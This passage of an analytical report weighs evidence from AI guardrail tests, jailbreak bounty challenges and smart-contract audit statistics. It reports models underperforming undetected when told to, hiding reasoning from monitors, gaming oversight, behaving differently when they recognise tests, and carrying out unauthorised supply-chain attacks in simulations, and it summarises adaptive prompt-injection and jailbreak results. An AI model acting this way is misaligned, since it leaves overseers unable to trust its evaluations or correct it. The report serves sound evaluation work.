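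The competition also allows a direct estimate of sensitivity, which is rare. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, so there was always a flaw to find. The automated search found it 69% of the time, while the static attacks had succeeded in none of the competition's scenarios. In the likelihood-ratio formula, with full coverage and no withheld findings, a pass against the automated search would multiply the odds that a safeguard is sound by about 3.2, and a pass against the static attacks would leave them unchanged. Because the humans' perfect score pools the efforts of a crowd, and few vendors will hire 500 testers, it is less informative than it looks.

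A much weaker attacker can also get past a safeguard. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model six rounds to improve each injection and told it only how often the injection had worked. They built their test partly on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents do jobs such as banking and travel booking while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The safeguard PIGuard blocked every static attack when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the improved attacks succeeded. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose only from zero to 4.6%. With PIGuard in place, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell by a quarter to a half.

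They also found that static attacks on an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed. Almost any filter placed in front of that agent would have appeared to stop nearly all of these attacks. A vendor's block rate therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how often the same attacks succeeded against the same agent with the filter switched off.

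### Permissions enforced outside the model

Prompting, training and filters depend on a model to judge text, whereas permission rules are based on what the agent is trying to do, and separate software enforces them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested whether such a defence survives an adaptive attack. They chose Progent, an open-source program that blocks any tool call its rules do not allow. Their agent ran on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and did AgentDojo tasks in three applications. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs.

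| Application | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace row lowers all the averages but is not evidence of how well Progent works, because the agent ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence. Excluding that row, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Progent still blocks most attacks, and the adaptive attack still does no better overall than the static one.

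There is good reason to expect this sort of result to carry over to new attacks. Rewording an invoice may fool a filter, but it makes no difference to a rule that allows payments only to listed suppliers. To get past the rule, an attacker has to reach the goal through actions the rule already allows, or get the rule changed. Most of what an adaptive attacker could vary is wording, so a static test of the rule is more representative than a static test of the filter.

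Progent is a less clear case because, although software does the checking, a language model writes the rules for each task and can widen them as the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at that model. They suspect that it failed partly because the wording meant to make the attack look safe to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

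The test was also limited to one hand-written attack template, with no automated search, and eight user tasks per application. The three runs repeated the same tasks with the agent's randomness set to zero, so their close agreement shows that the result is reproducible but adds little evidence about other tasks. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach. They acknowledge nearly all of these limits, and say the result is consistent with outside enforcement being harder to beat but does not establish it.

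Ma and colleagues ran a better test, using a stronger attacker against four defences that limit an agent's actions. Their attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent got past Progent 7.7% of the time. For DRIFT, which includes a language model that looks for suspicious instructions, the rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and what the agent may do with it, was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest loss of ordinary work. These defences mostly held, though some of their protection came from stopping the agent from doing things its user wanted.

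In contrast, *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of prompt injection, found that neither Progent nor a defence modelled on CaMeL reduced attack success by an amount distinguishable from chance. It tested both with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each. The researchers had adapted both defences to agents that work through a command line, and they limit their conclusion to those adaptations. One plausible explanation is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about tools restricts little. A buyer should therefore ask to see the actual rules, since "permissions enforced outside the model" can describe a strict list of permitted payments or rules that allow nearly everything.

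Even well-written rules can't prevent some harms. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to a calendar, the email has to influence the agent's actions, so a rule can't block that influence without blocking the task. Rules about actions also don't prevent harm in the text the agent writes, such as a misleading summary caused by a planted document.

### Naming the effort an attack takes

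Vendors can object that tests like Nasr and colleagues' are unfair because the researchers deliberately set no limit on computing power. A fraudster sending one fake invoice won't rent a cluster of processors to perfect it, so a safeguard that experts can defeat may still stop most attackers.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that some security, such as encryption, depends on how much computation an attack requires, but they do not think a defence is secure in this sense if rented hardware can beat it in a day. Attacks are also more economical than the objection suggests, because someone who finds wording that defeats a popular filter can send it to every company that uses the filter, so the cost per victim may be tiny. Almost anyone could also afford the six rounds that Ma and colleagues allowed.

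The objection is still partly right, because a safeguard that lengthens an attack from ten minutes to ten hours is useful. Reporting the attacker's effort along with the result gives the safeguard credit for that. Narisetty and colleagues cite such figures from a test in which an adaptive attacker from the security firm Gray Swan tried to hijack Claude Opus 4.5 while the model worked as a coding agent. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A vendor who quoted only the first figure would be telling the truth but would give buyers a very wrong idea of what a persistent attacker can do.

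If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, close to the actual figure, and at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure for a hundred attempts was 63%, which suggests that some targets fail quickly while others withstand many attempts. Testers therefore have to run the longer test, because they can't reliably calculate its result from the single-attempt rate.

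OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of result. For jailbreaks, it shows how the model does against attackers who adjust over several turns, by number of attempts, and counts a success for the model only if it resists every attempt. For prompt injections hidden in outside content, it gives an average per attempt. The model resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, which is about an eighteenfold drop in failures. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would still have a 19% chance of getting through at least once.

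OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red evaluations for the 99.79% figure, which may therefore overstate the model's robustness. The jailbreak test used attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training, so it is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. On a set of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra's failure rate was still 8.5% on these jailbreaks, compared with about 0.2% on the GPT-Red evaluations.

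### Open challenges and expert testing

An open challenge measures effort more directly, because people choose how to attack and the organiser can count their hours. Anthropic has run several to test a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, which has one filter for what users send and another for what the model writes. Anthropic trained the filters on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. It designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject.

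*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which set ten forbidden questions about weapons, such as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's public announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds the results of a week-long demonstration that anyone could attack, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a separate bounty programme for a later version of the safeguard. The table compares these with a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as The Decoder reported it.

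| Trial | Attackers | Effort | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited bounty | 183 active, of 405 invited | About 4,720 hours over two months | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, open demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours in a week | $55,000 paid to four winners | Four passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, later version | Bounty participants | Over 1,700 hours | Bounty | No attack answered all eight questions in comparable detail |
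| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 | Institute researchers | Six hours | None; official testing | Universal jailbreak for the hacking requests tested, including multi-step agent tasks |

The first two trials nearly agree statistically, although only the open demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. The first trial found none in about 4,720 hours, a figure estimated from usage logs with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate as high as one per 1,600 hours. The open demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours. If that was the true rate in both trials, the first had a 28% chance of finding nothing. Its thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak therefore did not prove that none existed.

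Hours are a poor unit for this calculation because one person's tenth hour builds on the first nine. If we count people instead, the 183 failures put a ceiling of about 1.6% on the share of such participants who would succeed. The demonstration's 339 participants produced one universal jailbreak, a rate well below that ceiling. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, so a demonstration that ended then would have found no universal jailbreak.

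Conditions in the two trials also differed from a real attack. In the demonstration, an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and patched weaknesses. Both conditions helped the attackers, but they had less financial incentive than a real thief would. The single top prize of $15,000 in the first trial comes to about $3 per hour of effort, while a thief who breaks a smart contract can keep whatever it holds.

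The first trial found a flaw that a test of the filter alone would have missed. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that the software around the filter was still delivering up to 128 tokens, perhaps a hundred words, after the filter had correctly flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers should attack the whole system as well as the filter.

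Specialists work much faster than contestants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. It also gives the best evidence that safeguards are improving: a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. The systems and forbidden subjects differed, so those hours are not directly comparable with Anthropic's thousands of hours, but they suggest that a few experienced testers may tell a buyer more than a large crowd.

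The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took the testers about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had put its effort into preventing biological misuse. The Institute found the same unevenness, and that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition to attack agents, a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A buyer can't assume that a newer or more capable model has better safeguards, or that a result for one kind of harm applies to another.

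After a developer blocks every reported attack, it can truthfully announce that none of them still works, but that claim rests on a static test of the new version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking how well the final version held up. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that OpenAI's system card for its next model, GPT-5.6, reports universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of the Institute's testing before launch. By that account, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

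Effort figures also go out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took an expert several hours to break before then may take much less time afterwards, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. A useful claim therefore includes a date, along with the attackers' skill, their access, the number of attempts and the kind of harm they were after.

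### Tasks that resemble ordinary work

A test with a realistic attacker can still mislead if the agent's tasks are unrealistic. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address with the new address included. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file. In the loosest requests, the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at some web address.

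With PIGuard protecting the GPT-4o-mini agent, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request was fully specified and 54.2% when it left the action open. An injection in a to-do list can look like another item, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands has little to detect. Ma and colleagues note that people typically give agents the less precise kinds of request, because they use agents to save effort. A vendor who tests with neat, complete requests will therefore see a lower failure rate than its customers do. The invoice agent belongs in the middle group at best, because it takes the payee and the amount from a document that a stranger wrote.

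The software an agent runs in also affects how realistic a test is. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran agents in three frameworks that companies use to build them, one of which belongs to the vendor that employs most of the researchers. Their 580 scenarios included missing data, failed tools and planted instructions. Simple guardrails that checked each tool call before it ran corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures and wrongly interfered in 0.5% of cases. Such guardrails can therefore be left on with little disruption, but they left about four in five failures uncorrected. The researchers also removed scenarios with more than one acceptable way to do the task, which made grading more reliable but the tasks less like ordinary office work.

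Two testers can reach different conclusions about the same model and both be correct, because they chose different tasks. OpenAI's system card presents GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries. Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A buyer whose agent installs and publishes software should give more weight to the Institute's finding. Other buyers should give more weight to whichever set of tasks is closer to their own.

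### Models that recognise a test

A test can copy the attacks and the tasks well and still be unrepresentative if the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose the invoice agent's model recognises 90% of the test cases and is extra careful in those. Only the other 10% show how it behaves in real use. In the worst case, where recognition prevents every failure, 300 passes provide only as much evidence as 30, and the ceiling on the failure rate in real use rises from 1% to about 10%. If the model recognises a share r of n test cases, the worst-case ceiling is about 3 / (n(1 − r)). For GPT-5.2, which labelled almost all traditional test cases as tests, that ceiling would be almost useless.

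Much less is known about how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour than about how often models recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. This offers limited reassurance and suggests that the worst case is too pessimistic for the models of 2025.

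Such searches depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought, the working notes it produces before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra can control those notes better than its predecessor could and is less likely to put incriminating information in them. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could do so undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring. It has not found Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Even so, a search of the notes that finds nothing suspicious is weaker evidence about Astra than it was about earlier models.

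In September 2026 OpenAI revised the card to distinguish metagaming, where the model's notes discuss how someone will grade or monitor the work, from oversight gaming, where the model also acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure. Only oversight gaming makes a pass misleading, though metagaming is easier to count. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the model's recognition of tests limits what the alignment tests can show, and that an absence of failures in them does not establish reliability in other settings.

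OpenAI also tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Tasks taken from real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented ones, so this comparison deserves more trust than a score on a familiar benchmark. But it still depends on the monitor that raises the flags, and the UK AI Security Institute warned in November that the way testers select attacks can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

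Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most for safeguards that consist of the model's own good behaviour, such as trained refusal or resistance to planted instructions. It matters somewhat less for a separate filter. A filter that only classifies text does not deliberately behave better during a test, although it may do better on test material that resembles its training data. Recognising a test makes no difference to a permission rule's check itself, since a payment cap blocks a $50,000 transfer whether or not the agent believes the money is real.

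A test of the whole system can still fail to test the cap. If the model responds to signs of a test by never requesting a forbidden payment, the record will show no losses whether or not the cap works. The buyer's engineers can avoid this by bypassing the model and sending forbidden payment requests directly to a test copy of the bank connection.

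## How often audited smart contracts were exploited

Tests can show that attackers can get past a safeguard, but not how often they will once the system is in use. The history of audited smart contracts is the closest thing to a record of how often this happens.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on DeFi (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), compares 776 protocols, 563 of which had an audit. By the end of April 2022, attackers had hit 56 of the 776, including 23 that had an audit. Attackers had therefore hit 4.1% of the audited protocols, which is the figure someone about to trust an audited protocol needs. People who cite the record of audited protocols often confuse this figure with the share of attacked protocols that had an audit, which was 41%.

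### The share of victims that had an audit

The first figure is easier to collect, since it takes only a list of thefts and a search for audit reports. Three firms that sell audits have published versions of it. Halborn examined the 100 largest DeFi thefts from 2014 to 2024. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026), from Oak Security, uses 218 incidents from the archive of the news site rekt.news. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026), compiled for the security company ack3, lists 135 incidents.

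| Source | Period | Incidents | Victims with an audit | Their share of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halborn | 2014–2024 | 100 largest | 20% | 10.8% |
| Beyer | January 2022 – March 2026 | 218 | 48% | 55% |
| Gattermayer and colleagues | January – June 2026 | 135 | 50% | 77% |

Halborn's figure is low partly because of the thefts it counts. *Breaking Down the Top 50 DeFi Hacks*, an earlier Halborn report in the same series, includes thefts from centralised exchanges, which are companies that hold customers' currency on their own systems and may have no smart contract to audit. It also includes thefts by developers from their own users. Halborn's list goes back to 2014, when hardly anyone offered such audits. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023, last revised October 2025) describes a market that grew from a handful of auditors in 2020 to more than a hundred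 by August 2025.

Missing information may matter even more. In Halborn's edition for 2016 to 2023, 20% of the victims had an audit, 39% had none, and the other 41% were in neither group. If all of that 41% had audits, the audited share would be 61%. Gattermayer and colleagues could not determine the audit history of 32 of their 135 victims, so the audited share in their sample could be anywhere from 50% to 74%.

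The lists also differ in what counts as an incident. For the same six months, Gattermayer and colleagues counted 135 incidents and $939.9 million in losses, while *Quill Ledger*, from another audit vendor, QuillAudits, counts 87 incidents and $935.3 million. The totals are nearly equal because a few large thefts account for most of the money. The median loss in the longer list was $413,000.

The share of victims that had been audited varies widely even within a single list. In Beyer's data, it was 70% in 2023 but only 29% in 2025. Better audits can hardly explain a drop that large in two years. The audited share of losses depends heavily on single events. Without the theft of about $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, it falls from 55% to 45% in Beyer's data.

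The main problem is that none of these lists includes the protocols that nobody attacked, so even a better list of attacks could not show whether audited protocols were attacked less often. In Beyer's list, 48% of the attacked protocols had audits. If 73% of all protocols had audits, as in Zhou and colleagues' data, then audited protocols were attacked at about a third of the rate of unaudited ones. If only 46% had audits, as Landsman and colleagues found in a larger sample, then audited protocols were attacked slightly more often.

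Audit firms can argue for their services whether the share of exploited projects that had been audited is high or low. Halborn writes that "only 20%" of the victims had an audit, which suggests that audits protect. Beyer, as well as Gattermayer and colleagues, report higher shares but point out that most of the weaknesses involved were outside what the auditors had examined, which suggests that clients should buy broader reviews. They may well be right. Gattermayer and colleagues also declare their interest and acknowledge that their data cannot measure how well audits work.

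### What the word "audited" adds

Zhou and colleagues' data include protocols that nobody attacked. They took every protocol listed in a public directory as running on Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain, two large blockchains, and matched the names to their own list of attacks. In the table, the odds of escaping attack are the number of protocols that were not attacked divided by the number that were.

| | Attacked | Escaped | Share attacked | Odds of escaping |
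|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 23 | 540 | 4.1% | 23.5 to 1 |
| Unaudited | 33 | 180 | 15.5% | 5.5 to 1 |
| All protocols | 56 | 720 | 7.2% | 12.9 to 1 |

The odds of escaping exploitation were 4.3 times as high for an audited protocol as for an unaudited one (23.5 divided by 5.5). That is the right comparison for someone choosing between an audited protocol and an unaudited one. Someone looking at a single protocol starts from the average odds, and learning that it was audited raises them by a factor of only 1.8 (23.5 divided by 12.9), which takes the chance of escaping from 92.8% to 95.9%.

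The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Some 75% of the protocols that escaped attack had an audit, compared with 41% of those that were attacked, which gives a ratio of 1.8. The ratio is small because most of these protocols had audits, so the average attack rate already reflects them. If only one protocol in twenty had an audit and the attack rates for audited and unaudited protocols stayed the same, the ratio would be about 4.1.

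Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a standard 95% interval for the factor of 4.3 runs from about 2.5 to 7.5. A bigger concern is that Zhou and colleagues took each protocol's audit status from databases as they stood on 20 June 2022, after the attacks. Some victims may have hired an auditor only after losing their money, and counting them as audited would make audits look less useful than they were. If 8 of the 23 audited victims hired their auditors after the attack, the factor would be about 8 instead of 4.3.

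The late date also causes an error in the opposite direction. A protocol that lost everything in its first month had little time to hire an auditor, while one that nobody attacked had until June 2022. Surviving protocols may therefore have more audits because they had more time to get them, and the table cannot separate this from any protection the audits gave.

Zhou and colleagues also had 181 incidents on their list but could match only 56 protocols to the directory, and they call the result a rough approximation. In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues studied 181 attacks from the same four years and counted only audits that came before the attack. They found that 43 victims, about a quarter, had been audited, compared with 41% of Zhou and colleagues' 56. Either some of the 56 were audited only after they were attacked, or most of the victims missing from the directory were unaudited.

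Zhou and colleagues also modelled how much harm each attack did. They found no strong evidence that preventive measures, meaning an earlier audit and the ability to pause the protocol in an emergency, reduced that harm (p = 0.21). This does not conflict with the table, since an audit could make an attack less likely without making it less harmful.

### Comparing similar protocols

Landsman and colleagues used a larger sample with better data on timing. They linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, about 200 of which were hacked. They counted a protocol as audited only if it had hired an auditor before launch, so a protocol could not count as audited just because it had survived long enough to hire one.

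In the simplest comparison by Landsman and colleagues, audited protocols had about 36% higher odds of a hack than unaudited ones, after adjustment for things like a protocol's size and type. The difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They do not think that audits cause hacks. They compare the result to the link between police stations and crime, which arises because a city builds more stations where there is more crime.

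Riskier protocols sought more audits. Among audited protocols, 25% used an oracle, compared with 12% of unaudited ones. An oracle is a program that brings in outside data such as prices, which gives attackers something to manipulate. Audited protocols were also about twice as likely to run across several blockchains, and the typical one held roughly four times as much money the day after launch. A protocol's function predicted hacks much better than whether it had been audited. Lending protocols had about four times the odds of a hack, other things being equal.

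The researchers used propensity score matching to compare similar protocols. They estimated each protocol's chance of having an audit from its size, type, funding and other characteristics, and paired each audited protocol with an unaudited one whose estimated chance was about the same. This gave 1,425 pairs. Within these pairs, the difference shrank to 16% higher odds of a hack for audited protocols. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 18% lower odds to 62% higher.

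That interval rules out anything like the fourfold advantage in Zhou and colleagues' table, provided that the pairs really were alike. They were alike in what the researchers could measure, but nobody measured the code's complexity or the programmers' skill. If an audit halved the odds of a hack, the audited protocols must have been about 2.3 times as risky as their partners in ways the matching missed. Hidden differences that large are possible, but it would be odd to assume them just to conclude that audits work.

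Matching cannot deal with hidden differences between audited and unaudited protocols, so the researchers also tried an instrumental variable. The ideal test would assign audits by lottery and compare how often the two groups were hacked. An instrumental variable is a substitute for that lottery, an outside event that pushed some protocols towards an audit and could not have affected hacks in any other way.

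The researchers chose an August 2022 announcement in which the FBI advised investors to check that a DeFi protocol had an independent code audit. They expected it to matter most to protocols whose users vote on how to run them, because those users could demand an audit. After the announcement, the audit rate among such protocols rose by 11 percentage points relative to the others. The researchers then tested whether hacks fell too.

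The estimate is too imprecise to settle that. Its standard error is four times its size, so the result is compatible with both a very large benefit and a very large harm. Only 8% of the protocols, about 330, had this form of government, and few protocols of any kind were hacked. The announcement was also a weak instrument. The published figures imply an F-statistic, a standard measure of an instrument's strength, of about 6, and economists often want at least 10.

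The paper's abstract states that, on average, audits do not reduce the likelihood of a breach, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The instrumental variable analysis provides almost no evidence either way, and the matched-pair comparison is evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a modest one. The introduction makes the more cautious claim that having any audit is "not reliably associated with lower breach risk".

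### Top-tier auditors and bug bounties

Because an average over all auditors could hide good ones, Landsman and colleagues looked separately at clients of top-tier firms, which they define as the three firms with the most clients over the previous six months. This definition measures popularity, which may not reflect the quality of a firm's work. They also looked at protocols with bug bounties, and they count as bounties any contests where many outsiders examine the same code for a share of a prize.

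| Comparison | Any audit before launch | Top-tier auditor | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, with adjustments | More hacks, borderline | More hacks | Fewer hacks |
| Corrected for who seeks an audit | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | Not tried |
| Instrumental variable | No detectable difference | Fewer hacks | Fewer hacks |

For top-tier firms, the favourable result comes only from instrumental variables. The main one uses the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reason that teams with their own programmers could then use AI to check their code, so they had less need for an expensive auditor. Teams that had a public code repository before launch are counted as having their own programmers. These teams hired top-tier firms much less often after ChatGPT's release, and Landsman and colleagues estimate that this change raised the risk of hacks.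 The corresponding estimate for the size of losses has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself, although the paper calls it significant. A further check, which uses each protocol's mix of blockchains instead of ChatGPT, also favours top-tier firms.

The ChatGPT instrument is doubtful because the release probably affected hacks directly. If AI helped these teams find flaws in their own code, they should have suffered fewer hacks whoever they hired. Landsman and colleagues argue that the release did not change the underlying flaws in a way that would bias the result, but they expected fewer audits because the teams could now check their own code more thoroughly.

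The paper then uses the same instrument for bounties. After ChatGPT's release, protocols with public code became more likely to offer a bounty. An instrument should affect the outcome only through the cause being estimated, but this one changed both top-tier audits and bounties, so neither estimate can separate the effect of those audits from that of bounties.

The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. The first analysis implies that the release of ChatGPT led to more hacks among protocols with public code, because fewer of them hired top-tier firms, whereas the second implies that it led to fewer hacks, because more of them had bounties. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since one analysis compares protocols by launch date and the other compares months in a protocol's life, but they suggest that the instrument is picking up something besides the audits and bounties.

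The estimated effect of bounties is also implausibly large. It implies that a bounty lowers the chance of a hack within six months by 28 percentage points, but only about 4% of protocols are hacked in their first six months, so most don't have a risk that high to begin with.

The simpler bounty comparisons don't use the instrument, but they have a problem with timing. Nearly 80% of hacks happen within six months of launch, and protocols usually open bounties after launch, so many of the months with a bounty come after the most dangerous period. Hacks also raise a protocol's chance of opening a bounty within six months by 15 to 20 percentage points, from around 10%. If a protocol opens a bounty after a hack that left it with no money to steal, the lack of further hacks will make bounties look protective.

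The size of the bounty result isn't believable, but there are still decent reasons to think that bounties help. Riskier protocols open more of them, which should make bounties look worse than they are. Bounties also stay open while the system is running. Landsman and colleagues also cite Code4rena, a contest platform that reports an average of 70 reviewers per contest, compared with two to four people in a typical audit team.

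### Information, repairs and selection

These comparisons mix three things: the information an audit gives about a program, any repairs the developers make to problems the auditor found, and the differences that already existed between the programs sent to auditors and the rest.

A developer deciding whether to pay for an audit wants to know how much the repairs will help, and selection in who hires auditors makes that harder to measure. A depositor who knows only that a protocol was audited wants to predict whether it will be exploited, and the accuracy of that prediction depends partly on selection. An audit is a good sign if cautious developers hire auditors, even when the auditor finds nothing, but it may be a bad sign if developers of dangerous products hire them, even when the auditor does excellent work.

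A depositor who also knows that the protocol is a large lending service with an oracle should compare it only with similar protocols. The matched pairs are closer to that comparison than Zhou and colleagues' table is, and among those pairs the audit made no detectable difference.

Feng and colleagues show that developers do not always repair the flaws an audit reports. They read the audit reports of the 43 audited projects that attackers later exploited. In 7 cases the report had mentioned the exploited flaw. The developers had fully repaired 2 of those flaws, partly repaired 1 and left 3 unrepaired, and the outcome of the last was unclear. In 11 cases the auditors had looked for the flaw and missed it. In the other 25 the report did not mention it.

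The 3 projects that ignored a warning had informative audits but did not repair the problems. A user who read the reports could have stayed away, but would have been misled by seeing only the word "audited". This is a good reason to read the report, and to look for the list of repairs before the list of findings.

The auditors' true sensitivity is probably higher than these cases suggest. They found the flaw 7 of the 18 times they looked for it (39%), but Feng and colleagues could study only projects that attackers had hit. If an auditor found a flaw and the developers repaired it properly, no attack followed and the case never entered the data. We can't tell from attacks alone how much higher the true sensitivity is, but a positive control, with flaws planted in the code, could measure it.

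Such an experiment would not measure the effect of repairs. The best evidence on that would come from a foundation that pays for audits, which could choose recipients at random from its applicants and follow all of them for a year. Because hacks are rare, the trial would need many applicants. If 5% of unaudited protocols are hacked and an audit halves that rate, it would need roughly 900 protocols in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

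### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

Auditing smart contracts is probably easier than auditing AI agents, and contract auditors have had years of public thefts to learn from. If their work has not clearly reduced the rate of hacks, a buyer should not assume that the first audits of AI agents will do better. But agents differ from contracts in ways that affect how much of this record applies to them.

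Developers usually cannot change a smart contract after launch, although some now build contracts whose code they can replace. A guardrail that uses a language model may change whenever the vendor updates the model, and the agent behind it may change too. An old audit is therefore likely to be less informative about a guardrail than about a contract. But the age of an audit can't be the main reason that contract audits show so little effect, because most hacks come within six months of launch, when an audit from just before launch is still recent. If new systems are the most vulnerable, each major update to an agent may bring back some of the risk of a launch.

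An agent's failures are also harder to count, because the company may miss them or not disclose them. If outsiders learned of only one failure in four, a known failure rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 16%. Worse, that share may differ between audited and unaudited companies. A company that pays for an audit probably keeps better logs and notices more of its own failures, so it could look less safe than a careless competitor that keeps no logs.

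Even on a public ledger, the absence of an attack is weak evidence that a program is sound. Beyer describes a study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that six analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. *An Empirical Study on Real Bug Fixes from Solidity Smart Contract Projects* (2022) notes that the share was this low despite the amounts at stake, but according to Beyer, a small number of the contracts held most of the money at risk, so thieves had little reason to attack the rest.

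Some of the flagged flaws were presumably harmless. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) tried to exploit 143 contracts from a collection of known vulnerable ones, using hand-written attacks, and succeeded on 91. Of the other 52, 30 had a flaw that was only theoretical, for example because only the contract's owner could trigger it. If the same proportions held among Perez and Livshits's contracts, attackers would still have exploited only about 3% of the exploitable ones. Automatic tools raise more false alarms than a curated collection, so the real share may be higher, but a large number of exploitable contracts were probably never exploited.

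So a buyer can't conclude from Zhou and colleagues' table that the roughly 93% of protocols that escaped attack were sound. Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published AI defences and got past all of them. The two results don't conflict, because Zhou and colleagues counted actual break-ins, whereas Nasr and colleagues tested whether a break-in was possible. A buyer who took 93% as the initial probability that a guardrail is sound would be far too confident.

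The attacker's potential gain is a better guide to the starting odds of trouble. An invoice agent that can send payments offers the same reward as a contract full of deposits, so its owner should expect people to keep looking for flaws. An agent that summarises public documents may go years without an attack and still be easy to break. If its owner later connects it to the company's bank account, those years will be almost no evidence of how well it can resist attacks.

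The record supports only a rough range for how much weight the audit label alone deserves. If Zhou and colleagues' attack rates are right, and if audits of guardrails are still rare, learning that a guardrail was audited could multiply the odds that it escapes attack by about 4. Landsman and colleagues' matched pairs suggest a factor close to 1. Their comparison is better designed, so a buyer who knows only that an audit took place should use a factor below 2. A vendor who wants more credit than that has to show what the auditor examined and what the developers repaired.

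## Which parts and versions an audit covered

An auditor examines certain files, in a certain version, for certain kinds of flaw, but people then call the whole product "audited". Gattermayer and colleagues checked how often this difference matters in their 135 incidents from the first half of 2026. They found public audit reports from before the attack for 68 of the victims, and compared what the auditors had examined with the route the attacker took. In 46 cases no audit had covered the route, in 20 at least one had, and in 2 the public evidence was not enough to tell.

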